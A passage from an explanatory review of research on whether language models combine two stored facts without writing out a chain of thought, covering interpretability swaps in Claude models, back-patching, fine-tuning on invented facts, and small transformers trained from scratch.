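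To swap the bridge entity, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into a prompt about states.

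The graph also contains positive links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs real two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut, both of which favour Austin. Many texts mention both Dallas and Austin, so a strict co-occurrence filter like the one for SOCRATES would drop this question even though the model also reaches the answer through Texas.

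The swap can't show how much of Austin's usual probability comes through Texas, or whether that route normally contributes more than the direct one. Sacramento became the top answer even though the Dallas features stayed in place and the direct route presumably still favoured Austin. But the researchers suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger intervention than setting them to zero.

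Attribution graphs also have limits that make it hard to generalise from the Dallas example to other questions. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successes. That quarter is the method's success rate, so it doesn't show how often Claude reasons in two steps. The replacement model reproduces Claude imperfectly, and the researchers can't interpret the part it misses. It also copies the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can't show why the last token attends to one earlier token rather than another.

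The graph might show a chain of steps that doesn't exist in Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in Claude's actual output. The method is also poorly suited to testing hundreds of two-hop questions because, according to Anthropic, it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the graph of a prompt with only tens of words.

### How often a swap changes the answer

Gurnee and colleagues used a method that needs no hand-built graph for each prompt, so they could report a rate. Their Jacobian lens is a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, they computed how a small change in a hidden state affects the final-layer states at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over tokens and a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J(ℓ), which they apply before the output matrix:

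lens(x) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) x))

The averaging gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction in every layer. Moving a hidden state in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, across many contexts, to write "spider" now or later. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and measure how much of each the hidden state x contains. They then exchange the two amounts:

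c = V⁺x

x′ = x + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c holds the two amounts and σ swaps them. The part of the hidden state outside those two directions stays the same.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

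They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original bridge entity. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the swap worked only by inserting the answer, since the direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6". They swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If swapping the bridge entity worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth, but the bridge entity swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth.

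In a further test on 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a representation of each bridge entity by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They split each representation into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the swap from affecting the lens directions in later layers. A probe could therefore read the bridge entity accurately from parts of the hidden state that have little influence on the answer.

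The swaps show that the model will follow a new bridge entity, but not that it depends on such representations in normal use. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across their widest range of layers, accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. However, accuracy also fell on open trivia questions, so the removal did not impair only the chaining of facts.

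The swaps and the removal together are good evidence that unmodified Claude models use the bridge entity on many easy two-hop questions. They don't establish how often, because a swap can fail if the model used a shortcut, if the lens missed the bridge entity, or if the model didn't know the matching fact about the replacement entity.

In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another on questions such as what the capital of France is or which language its people speak. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens represents them poorly. A failed swap on one of Greenblatt's chains, which link facts through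 numbers, therefore wouldn't show that the model had skipped the number.

These two-hop results cover three models from 2025. The researchers also used Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but only in other experiments. Outsiders can't repeat the swaps on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Repairing failed questions

The Claude experiments used questions the model could already answer. When a model knows both facts but still answers incorrectly, its answer can show how far it got in the two-hop reasoning. Li and colleagues sorted errors by Llama 2 7B into four main groups, using 200 two-hop examples from *MQuAKE*.

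| What the model did | Example of a question | Right answer | Model's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the bridge entity | Head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen | Emmanuel Macron | France | 36% |
| Lost the bridge entity | Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United States | United Kingdom or Italy | 15% |
| Named something related to the bridge entity | Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Washington, D.C. | Los Angeles or New York | 14% |
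| Took a shortcut from the first entity | Home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia | England | Italy | 12% |

In the first and third groups, which make up half of the examples, the model seems to have found the bridge entity and then failed on the second hop. The evidence is particularly clear when the model names France, because France then appears in the output and not just in a decoder's reading.

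Biran and colleagues tested whether such failures happen because the second hop starts too late. Their method, back-patching, moves a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one in the same question. Suppose, as before, that a model stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and Lennon's spouse in layer 10. The researchers save the hidden state of "Imagine" after layer 20, when it represents Lennon, then run the question again with that state inserted before layer 10. Layer 10 can now look up his spouse, and the later layers process the result.

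They applied back-patching to the failed questions at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") and at the last token of the prompt. A question counted as repaired if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The number of possible pairs in the table is L(L − 1)/2 for a model with L layers.

| Model | Possible pairs of layers | Repaired at the first entity | Repaired at the last token |
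|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

These rates are hard to interpret because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works. If each patch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one of 496 independent patches would succeed on 1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ = 39% of questions, the same as the rate for Llama 3 8B at the first entity. Patches between neighbouring layers probably have similar effects, so the attempts aren't independent and fewer questions would be repaired by accident. Accidental success is still plausible, because Patchscopes had already found the right answer in the hidden states for 40% of the questions Llama 3 8B failed, and a small disturbance might be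 enough to make that answer the top prediction.

The number of attempts can't explain all the differences between models, since Pythia 6.9B has one of the highest repair rates and the fewest pairs. The locations of the successful patches also partly fit the hypothesis. At the last token in Llama 2 13B, most successful patches moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one, where the model could use knowledge stored only in early layers. At the first entity, most came from fairly low layers, where the model had not yet completed the first hop. Those patches may have helped it finish identifying the bridge entity, rather than giving it a second chance to look up the spouse.

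As a control, Biran and colleagues applied back-patching to questions the models had already answered correctly, and the success rate stayed at 100%. This is a weak check because, under the same rule, a question counts as a success if just one pair of layers leaves the right answer in place. It doesn't show that a typical patch is harmless. The main text reports no comparison with random vectors or with states from unrelated questions. Either would help distinguish a useful second lookup from a disturbance that happens to produce the right answer.

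Choosing one pair of layers on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would give a better estimate. Biran and colleagues leave the choice of layers to future work and say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions. Their results show that some rearrangement of the model's own computation yields the right answer for many failed questions, but not how many failures happen because the needed fact is stored too early.

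Li and colleagues tried to permanently repair failures on two-hop questions. They ran the second hop alone, for example "The head of state of France is", and copied the outputs of single components into the run of the full two-hop question. Copying the outputs of attention components around layers 18 and 19 raised the probability of the right answer most. Their editing method, CREME, changes the weights of such a component so that it produces the helpful output without copying.

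The second-hop prompt names France, so the model may already be retrieving Macron by layer 18. In that case, the patch would supply the answer instead of the missing bridge entity. But Li and colleagues report that an edit also helps with other questions that share the same first fact. Inserting Macron's name wouldn't help the model name the capital of ORLAN's country, so this result suggests that the edit does more than insert one answer.

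Neither kind of repair counts towards what the original model can do. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions, answers 40 of them correctly, and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly after back-patching. Its latent composability is still 40%. The 30 repairs suggest that its weights held enough information for a different computation to succeed. Such repairs are most relevant to models with recurrent depth, which can do something similar without intervention.

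## Fine-tuning models on invented facts

Researchers use invented facts because even the filters for SOCRATES could not rule out that a model had seen an answer in private training data. For example, two invented facts are that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. No existing text connects this fictional Russ with Showing. As long as the fine-tuning documents don't connect them either, a model that reliably answers questions like "Where was Russ's spouse born?" must be combining the two facts.

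Balesni, Korbak and Evans published detailed tests of this kind in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), which they revised in 2025 as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The results of the four fine-tuning experiments in the revised version range from complete failure to clear success, depending on how the model learned the facts.

### Teaching facts and training a skill

Researchers fine-tune models on invented facts for two purposes that are easy to confuse. They can teach a model new facts by training it on sentences such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". A two-hop question about Russ then tests whether the model can already combine facts. They can also train the model to combine facts, by adding solved two-hop questions about other people, each with only a city as its answer. A question about Russ then tests whether this training carries over to people who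 weren't in those questions.

Practice might help a model that fails after learning only the facts, but if the model then succeeds, it may have gained the ability only through that practice. The skill it learns can also be narrow. A model that has learned to find the birthplaces of spouses may be no better at finding the founders of record labels.

### Two invented facts in separate documents

The first experiment taught models facts and trained them to answer two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. They wrote every question in 30 ways, because paraphrases help a model learn a fact instead of a particular sentence. For 450 triplets, the training data contained both facts and solved two-hop questions, half with a written CoT and half with only the answer. For the other 243, it contained only the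 two facts, in separate documents, and the two-hop questions about those triplets served as the test.

| Training examples | 450 practice triplets | 243 test triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop questions | 27,000 | 14,580 |
| Two-hop questions with a CoT | 13,500 | 0 |
| Two-hop questions with a direct answer | 13,500 | 0 |

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these 68,580 examples. All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test triplets when they could write a CoT. GPT-4o did worse with a CoT than the smaller GPT-4o mini, perhaps because OpenAI's fine-tuning service is less effective at teaching GPT-4o new facts. When the models had to answer directly, they did no better than chance, and Llama averaged 0% over three training runs.

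Accuracy can miss partial progress, so the researchers also measured the loss on each direct answer:

loss = −ln p(correct city)

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 200 cities, so that Showing gets 0.5%. If the model then learns a weak link from Russ to Showing that raises this probability to 5%, it will still usually name another city, but its loss on the question about Russ will fall from 5.3 to 3.0. Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on shuffled answers, which pair Russ's question with someone else's city. For Llama and Qwen, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models had no detectable preference for the right city.

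Training on two-hop examples did not improve Llama's direct answers. They stayed at chance when the researchers trained it on the single facts alone, and also when they added direct two-hop answers but no CoT examples. Leaving out the CoT examples made its CoT answers much worse, so training on examples can improve two-hop reasoning when the model writes out the steps.

The practice questions may have been poorly suited to teaching a model to combine facts. Each bridge entity in this dataset appears in only two facts and at most one two-hop question. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that a model might therefore memorise the practice answers, and that a higher ratio of two-hop questions to facts might push it towards combining the facts. All 13,500 practice examples also use the same pair of relations, so they are less varied than a reader might expect from so large a set.

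### Forcing the order of storage and the first hop

In their second experiment, Balesni and colleagues tried to remove two possible obstacles by changing the training. One was the storage problem, where the model stores the second fact in a lower layer than the first. They trained Llama in stages, updating only selected layers at each stage, so that the spouse facts would lie below the birthplace facts. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with a CoT, which makes the result harder to interpret than the first experiment's.

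The other possible obstacle was that the model never identified Hay in the first place. The researchers added a second term to the training objective, which rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its hidden states:

total loss = language modelling loss + c × bridge entity loss

The bridge entity loss was measured either by decoding the hidden state with the logit lens or by comparing it with the model's input embedding for "Hay". The constant c sets the strength of the reward. The loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions, and direct two-hop accuracy didn't improve.

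The model had apparently learned which spouse to represent for each practice question without learning to look spouses up. Llama didn't identify Hay on the test questions, so the experiment can't show whether it would have found the right city if it had. Balesni and colleagues also point out that they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity, not for using it. Rewarding its use would require second-order gradients (gradients of gradients), which are hard to implement when training large models across several processors.

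### Facts that share a document or a prompt

The third experiment repeats the first, except that the two facts about each triplet always appear in the same training document. The spouse fact comes first because of the reversal curse, a known weakness in which a model that learns "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A". With this change, Llama answered some of the direct two-hop questions about the test triplets correctly.

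It also answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in random order with the facts from ten other triplets. That fits a later finding by Detkov and colleagues that large open models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt supplied the facts.

Success is weaker evidence of reasoning when the two facts appear in the same training document than when they appear in separate ones. Balesni and colleagues note that a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a model to associate the two directly. Invented facts are meant to exclude this shortcut.

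Some experiments put other text between the two facts to make such an association harder. Sentences about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered Llama's accuracy, though it stayed above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was still lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones.

A reader of the researchers' forum post pointed out that a model could produce this pattern without two-hop reasoning, by remembering which cities appeared in the same document as Russ and guessing among them. With three other couples, the document names four cities, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. With ten other couples, choosing among eleven cities would still improve the loss. One of the researchers agreed that they should have compared the scores with such guessing, and said he was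 sympathetic to the view that success with a shared document doesn't count as true reasoning.

The same reader then reran the test with three other couples and found large differences between seeds, the random starting points of training runs. With one seed, the model scored about 25%, compared with the paper's average of about 5%. The researcher confirmed that results varied a lot between runs and that the published figures are averages of three runs. The reader suspected that models memorise the facts in most runs but occasionally learn to combine them. That is possible, but a model would also score about 25% by guessing at random among the four cities in the document. A better test is whether the right city comes up more often than each of the other three.

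Such variation can't explain the failure in the first experiment, because Llama's average there was 0%, so every run must have scored zero. An average of 5%, by contrast, could come from one successful run among several failures.

Which facts appear together may also matter when models train on ordinary text. Developers often save computation by packing several documents into one training sequence. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested whether packing helps models combine information from different Wikipedia articles. They trained three small models on the articles from two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and then trained them to answer the questions. Llama 3.2 3B scored 57% on HotpotQA and 62% on 2WikiMultiHopQA when each sequence held one article, and 68% and 79% when it held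 six.

The benefit depended on letting tokens in one article attend to the articles before it and on remixing the articles on each pass through the data. Gemma 2 2B scored 59% on HotpotQA without packing and 64% with pairs remixed on each pass, but only 57% when each article always had the same partner. The pairs came from lists that contained the articles needed for a question along with irrelevant ones. In a list of ten, random pairing would put two particular articles together about once in nine passes, so both articles needed for a question sometimes appeared side by side in training.

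However, "latent" in this study means that the articles are missing from the prompt, so the model has to recall them from its weights. Prato and colleagues trained the models to write out the titles and text of the relevant articles before answering, which is a form of CoT. They say that models did consistently worse without this step, but their main results don't include direct answers. The articles are also real, so the models may have seen them in pretraining. The scores show that packing can improve recall and written multi-hop answers, but not whether it helps a model combine facts in a single forward pass.

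### An invented fact joined to a natural one

In their fourth experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second. They adapted the design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. They then asked it when her favourite language was released or who created it. The training data contained no solved two-hop questions, so the test measures a skill the model already had.

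The researchers made 17 datasets of about 20 invented facts each, covering subjects such as programming languages and countries of birth. They fine-tuned Llama three times on each dataset and asked 63 kinds of two-hop question in total. The models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. They answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought.

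The 20% includes questions for which the model didn't know the second fact, so it understates latent composability. A rough correction divides by the share of questions for which the model knew both facts:

0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65) ≈ 0.31

By this estimate, Llama composed about 31% of the pairs of facts it knew. The calculation assumes that every correct two-hop answer came from a question where Llama knew both facts. If Llama also guessed 5% of the remaining questions correctly, the estimate would drop to about 28%. The calculation also divides one average by another, and results varied widely between kinds of entity, so 31% may not be typical of any particular kind.

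Guessing is a bigger concern here than with invented cities, because a model that always answers "object-oriented" when asked about a programming language's style will sometimes be right. Shuffling the answers among the people would not change how often that model is right. The tested model's loss was well below its loss on shuffled answers when the answers were correct, so its answers depended on which person the question named.

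Balesni and colleagues state that shortcuts can't produce above-chance scores in this experiment. This may be slightly too strong, since one of their examples gives Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model can't guess someone's favourite programming language from their name, though, so such hints are unlikely to explain the overall result.

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why the results differed so much from those of the first experiment. In the fourth experiment, they trained for 20 passes through the data instead of one, used a much lower learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and didn't paraphrase the facts. Their preliminary tests indicated that none of these changes accounted for the difference, but they don't mention testing the number of new facts Llama had to learn at a time, which fell from nearly 1,400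 in the first experiment to about 20 in the fourth.

Some natural facts may also be more usable than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert facts, which a model can recall but not build on in a given task. The paper tests a looser inference than a two-hop question, such as whether a model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris also answers "crab" for Munich. The ease with which a linear method could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning predicted success better than the model's recall of that fact did. If two-hop questions work similarly, a rate of 31% could mean that Llama composes some facts reliably and others hardly ever.

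### Why the curse disappeared from the title

The 2024 version of the paper had no experiment with natural second facts. It called models' complete failure to combine separately learned facts the "Two-Hop Curse" and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation, like the reversal curse. It also supported this with results on real-world questions, where nine leading models gave no correct direct answers in more than half of the categories.

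The fourth experiment contradicted the general claim. Llama learned about Scala in pretraining and about Hassan-Virtanen in fine-tuning, so it had certainly learned the two facts separately, yet it sometimes combined them. In the 2025 version, Balesni and colleagues no longer claim that models lack a general ability to combine separately learned facts, but they still report that models fail when both facts are invented and appear in separate documents. Their main conclusion is now that such tests can produce both spurious failures and spurious successes.

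In the forum discussion, one of the researchers agreed that two-hop latent reasoning is unreliable, and said they had not meant to suggest that it "just works". They had also advised researchers interested in oversight to move on from two-hop questions and test directly whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour. When a reader objected that simple experiments could still uncover other limitations like the reversal curse, the researcher conceded that they might have over-corrected after an unexpected result.

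### Using an invented fact as the second hop

Balesni and colleagues tested invented facts only in the first hop when the other fact was natural. Feng and colleagues had already tested both positions. They paired 20 fictional people with 20 well-known cities and fine-tuned OLMo 7B on one of two kinds of fact:

- The invented fact comes first. The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and has to say what language people speak in his city.
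- The invented fact comes second. The model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and has to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji, a temple in Tokyo.

They ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them and counted how many came before the right one, rather than scoring whether the model wrote the right answer. A perfect score is 0, and random ordering gives 9.5 on average. To see which layers matter, they also repeated the fine-tuning with some of OLMo's 32 layers frozen, so training could not change them.

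| Frozen layers | Invented first fact | Invented second fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

An invented fact can therefore serve as the second hop, though less reliably. With no layers frozen, the right mayor ranked behind about two of the other 19 names on average. The perfect score for the invented first fact doesn't conflict with the 20% that Balesni and colleagues found, because "Japanese" only has to be more probable than 19 other languages, even if the model would have written something else. The languages of major cities are also very well known.

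The model still learned the single facts almost perfectly whichever of these layers were frozen, as long as some could still be trained. But freezing affected whether it could use the facts in two-hop questions. It could use an invented first fact when fine-tuning could store it in the first 24 layers, and an invented second fact when fine-tuning could store it in the last 8. This is expected if the model looks up the two facts in sequence. Freezing the early layers improved the score for the second fact from 1.80 to 0.50, presumably because it forced the model to store the fact where the second lookup takes place.

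*Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two routes for retrieving fine-tuned facts. A model can add the information while it processes the entity's name, or recall it at the last token. Either route is sometimes enough alone, but some cases require both.

Where the facts were stored made a large difference when one fact was natural, but almost none when Balesni and colleagues forced two invented facts into the right order. The wrong order therefore can't be the only obstacle to two-hop reasoning over invented facts.

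Feng and colleagues' results are best read as evidence of what can happen under favourable conditions, because the researchers focused on the learning rates at which the model most reliably combined facts. At a rate about three times higher, OLMo still learned the single facts but did clearly worse on the two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B could all use an invented first fact at some learning rates. They did worse with an invented second fact, although their rankings improved substantially in every run. A researcher who tried only one learning rate on one model might well have concluded that the ability didn't exist.

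### Training the skill itself

Feng and colleagues also trained models to draw a new kind of conclusion. They paired each city with an animal, such as Tokyo with a tiger, and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe daxes Tokyo, then he wugs the tiger. They trained OLMo on facts and conclusions about 80 people, taught it only the facts about 20 new people, and tested whether it could supply the conclusions about those 20.

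OLMo did much better on the new people when it learned the facts about the first 80 before or alongside the conclusions than when it learned the conclusions first. Feng and colleagues argue that a model can learn to derive a conclusion only if it already knows the fact behind it. If it meets "John Doe wugs the tiger" before it knows about Tokyo, it can only memorise the sentence.

They then separated the skill from the facts inside the model's weights. They took the weights of a model that had learned the facts and then the conclusions, and subtracted its weights from before it learned the conclusions. They added the difference to another copy of the model, which had learned to match the same people with different cities:

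W(graft) = W(new facts) + [W(old facts, then conclusions) − W(old facts)]

The second model would give the old animals if the difference contained only memorised conclusions, and animals that matched its own cities if the difference contained a way of turning a stored city into an animal. The rank of the matching animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13, but only to 8.38 in a control where the difference came from a model that had learned the conclusions without the facts. The rank of the old animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the difference held some memorised conclusions too. The other three models showed more memorisation, and their results depended more on the training settings.

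This is good evidence that fine-tuning can train a model to use stored facts in a new way. The skill carried over to the 20 new people, but they were matched with the same cities as the first 80, so the experiment did not test whether it also carries over to new cities or relations.

Two studies of synthetic facts suggest that how well a model generalises from two-hop training depends heavily on which facts that training includes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes an eight-layer model trained from scratch on single facts and some two-hop questions. The model learned to combine facts it had never seen paired, as long as the second fact had appeared as the second hop in other two-hop questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found a stricter limit. Without chain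 of thought, its models failed whenever the two-hop training had systematically left out any component of either hop, even though they had seen every fact on its own.

Both results would predict the failure in Balesni and colleagues' first experiment, where the facts about the test triplets never appeared in a two-hop question. They fit less well with Feng and colleagues' finding that OLMo can partly use an invented second fact. But unlike the small models, OLMo had been through a long pretraining on ordinary text.

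Training with enough variety may work better. A reader commenting on Balesni and colleagues' forum post described a matching game with sets such as countries, colours, numbers and animals. The reader trained models to match some pairs of sets, such as countries with animals, then tested them on pairs of sets they had not been trained on. Toy models and a model from the Pythia family learned to match the new pairs. Gemma 3 1B did not, but the reader had fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. This result is informal, and the matches are invented.

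Models can also learn to answer longer chains directly. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The models succeeded, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

No study seems to have trained models to give direct two-hop answers about natural facts and then tested them on relations left out of that training. Researchers could, for example, train a model to name the capital or anthem of the country where a university is located, then ask it for that country's calling code. If its score on calling codes also rose, the training would have improved something more general than the recall of capitals and anthems. Researchers would still need a filter like the one for SOCRATES, since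 the model might have memorised some of the answers in pretraining.

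## Why separately learned facts often fail to combine

The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could state that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but without a chain of thought they couldn't say where Russ's spouse was born. Forcing the models to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help. Balesni and colleagues speculate that the failure comes from how a model represents Hay.

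When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", training pushes it towards a hidden state that makes "Hay" the most probable next token, so Hay is represented as an output. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", the name is already in the text, and the model looks up the birthplace from the vector it assigns to the input token "Hay". Nothing in training requires these two representations to be similar. When the model is asked where Russ's spouse was born, it has only the output representation of Hay, and the birthplace lookup may not work from that.

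A CoT avoids this mismatch because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as an ordinary token. The mismatch can occur even when the facts are stored in the right order. If a model stored the spouse fact in layer 20 and the birthplace fact in layer 25, layer 25 might still not map the vector it receives to Hay.

Balesni and colleagues did not test this directly. One of their interventions rewarded the model when its hidden states resembled the input vector for "Hay", but the model learned to produce such states only on the practice questions, so the result provides little evidence about the hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis in a pretrained model is hard because nobody knows exactly how pretraining used each fact. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch, choosing every training example themselves.

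### Facts that never appear in a two-hop question

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, created an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 randomly chosen relations, each leading to another random entity, for a total of 40,000 single-hop facts. Every entity and relation is one token. If the tokens were words rather than meaningless symbols, a fact might read "Anna, boss, Boris" and a two-hop question with its answer might read "Anna, boss, birthplace, Lisbon".

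Researchers trained an eight-layer model on all 40,000 facts and on some of the two-hop questions that can be formed from 95% of those facts. We call the facts in that 95% practised, because they also appear within two-hop questions during training, and the other 5% unpractised, because they appear only on their own.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. Accuracy on these questions kept rising and approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On questions that chain two unpractised facts, the model made no progress even after 2 million steps.

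How soon the model generalised depended on one ratio:

φ = two-hop questions in training / practised single-hop facts

The results above are for φ = 7.2. At φ = 18, the model answered 96.7% of new questions about practised facts correctly before it had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio did not have this effect. Larger models needed fewer training steps but still failed on unpractised facts.

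Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. At φ = 7.2, a model that memorises everything must store 313,600 items, made up of 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A model that composes facts stores at most 80,000, because it needs one copy of each fact in its lower layers for the first hop and another in its upper layers for the second. The model learns to memorise first, but training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less. A stronger penalty made the model generalise sooner.

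The same explanation covers the failure to combine separately learned facts. Unless some training question uses Boris's birthplace as a second hop, training doesn't push the model to store a second copy of that fact in its upper layers.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model can use unpractised facts when it can look them up in parallel. They trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. After enough training, it could also compare entities whose ages had never appeared in a comparison, because both lookups can use the same copy of the facts stored in the lower layers. The model had therefore learned the unpractised facts well enough to use them, though not as the second hop of a two-hop question.

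Their logit lens readings show that finding the bridge entity with a probe is not enough to establish two-hop reasoning. The entity was readable at layer 5 even while the model was mostly memorising its answers and that hidden state had little influence on its output. It was also readable on questions with two unpractised facts, which the model never learned to answer.

### Evidence for two copies

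If a model needs two copies of each fact to compose them, the facts should take up twice as much of its storage. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose tested this using an earlier estimate that a fully trained transformer can hold about 2 bits of factual information per parameter.

As a simplified example, suppose there are 10,000 people, each with 17 relations to others. Identifying one person out of 10,000 takes log₂(10,000) = 13.3 bits, so storing each of the 170,000 facts once takes about 2.3 million bits. Following two relations in a row from each person gives 10,000 × 17 × 17 = 2.89 million two-hop questions.

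| How the model answers | What it stores | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same lookup twice | Each fact once | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Uses a separate lookup for each hop | Each fact twice | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Memorises every two-hop answer | 2.89 million answers | 38 million | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained four-layer models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. When the models answered two-hop questions directly, the amount they learned was far more consistent with storing each fact twice than with storing it once or memorising every two-hop answer. When they wrote out a chain of thought, they learned more than models of their size could if they stored each fact twice, and approached the limit for storing it once. This makes sense because writing out the bridge entity lets the model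 use its lower layers again for the second hop.

The evidence is indirect. Their single-hop models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter, not 2, and the deeper, 12-layer models gave less consistent results. The test also relies on an assumed storage limit to infer the method, so an error in the limit would affect the inference. But the conclusion agrees with how the same models generalised, and Wang and colleagues had already reached it in a different way.

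Trained linear probes, by contrast, did not distinguish models that composed facts from models that memorised two-hop answers. The bridge entity was no easier to read in the first group than in the second.

### Four types of two-hop question

Wang and colleagues tested questions where both facts were practised or neither was. In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues added the two cases where only one fact was practised, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They used the same kind of artificial world, with 38,000 practised and 2,000 unpractised facts, and the same ratio of 7.2.

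Suppose the model has learned six facts and can state each one: Anna and Carl work for Boris, Emil and Farah work for Dora, Boris was born in Lisbon, and Dora was born in Oslo. Training also included other two-hop questions that rely on some of these facts, such as "Who employs Anna's boss?" and "Where was Greta's teacher born?" Greta's teacher is also Boris.

| Question | First fact | Second fact | Result |
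|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Anna's boss born? | Anna's boss is Boris (practised) | Boris was born in Lisbon (practised) | Perfect after long training |
| Where was Carl's boss born? | Carl's boss is Boris (unpractised) | Boris was born in Lisbon (practised) | Improves later still |
| Where was Emil's boss born? | Emil's boss is Dora (practised) | Dora was born in Oslo (unpractised) | Near chance |
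| Where was Farah's boss born? | Farah's boss is Dora (unpractised) | Dora was born in Oslo (unpractised) | Near chance |

Success depends on whether the second fact has appeared in a two-hop question. The labels apply to individual facts rather than to people. If Dora is Emil's boss, and her employer is a practised fact but her birthplace is not, the model can learn to answer who employs Emil's boss but fail to answer where Emil's boss was born.

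The result for questions like Carl's is less certain than the others. Zhang and colleagues say that the model generalises reliably whenever the second fact is practised, but they also describe its improvement on these questions as partial. Johnston and colleagues' models never succeeded when two-hop training left out the first fact. Those models were much smaller and close to the limit of what they could store, which may explain the disagreement.

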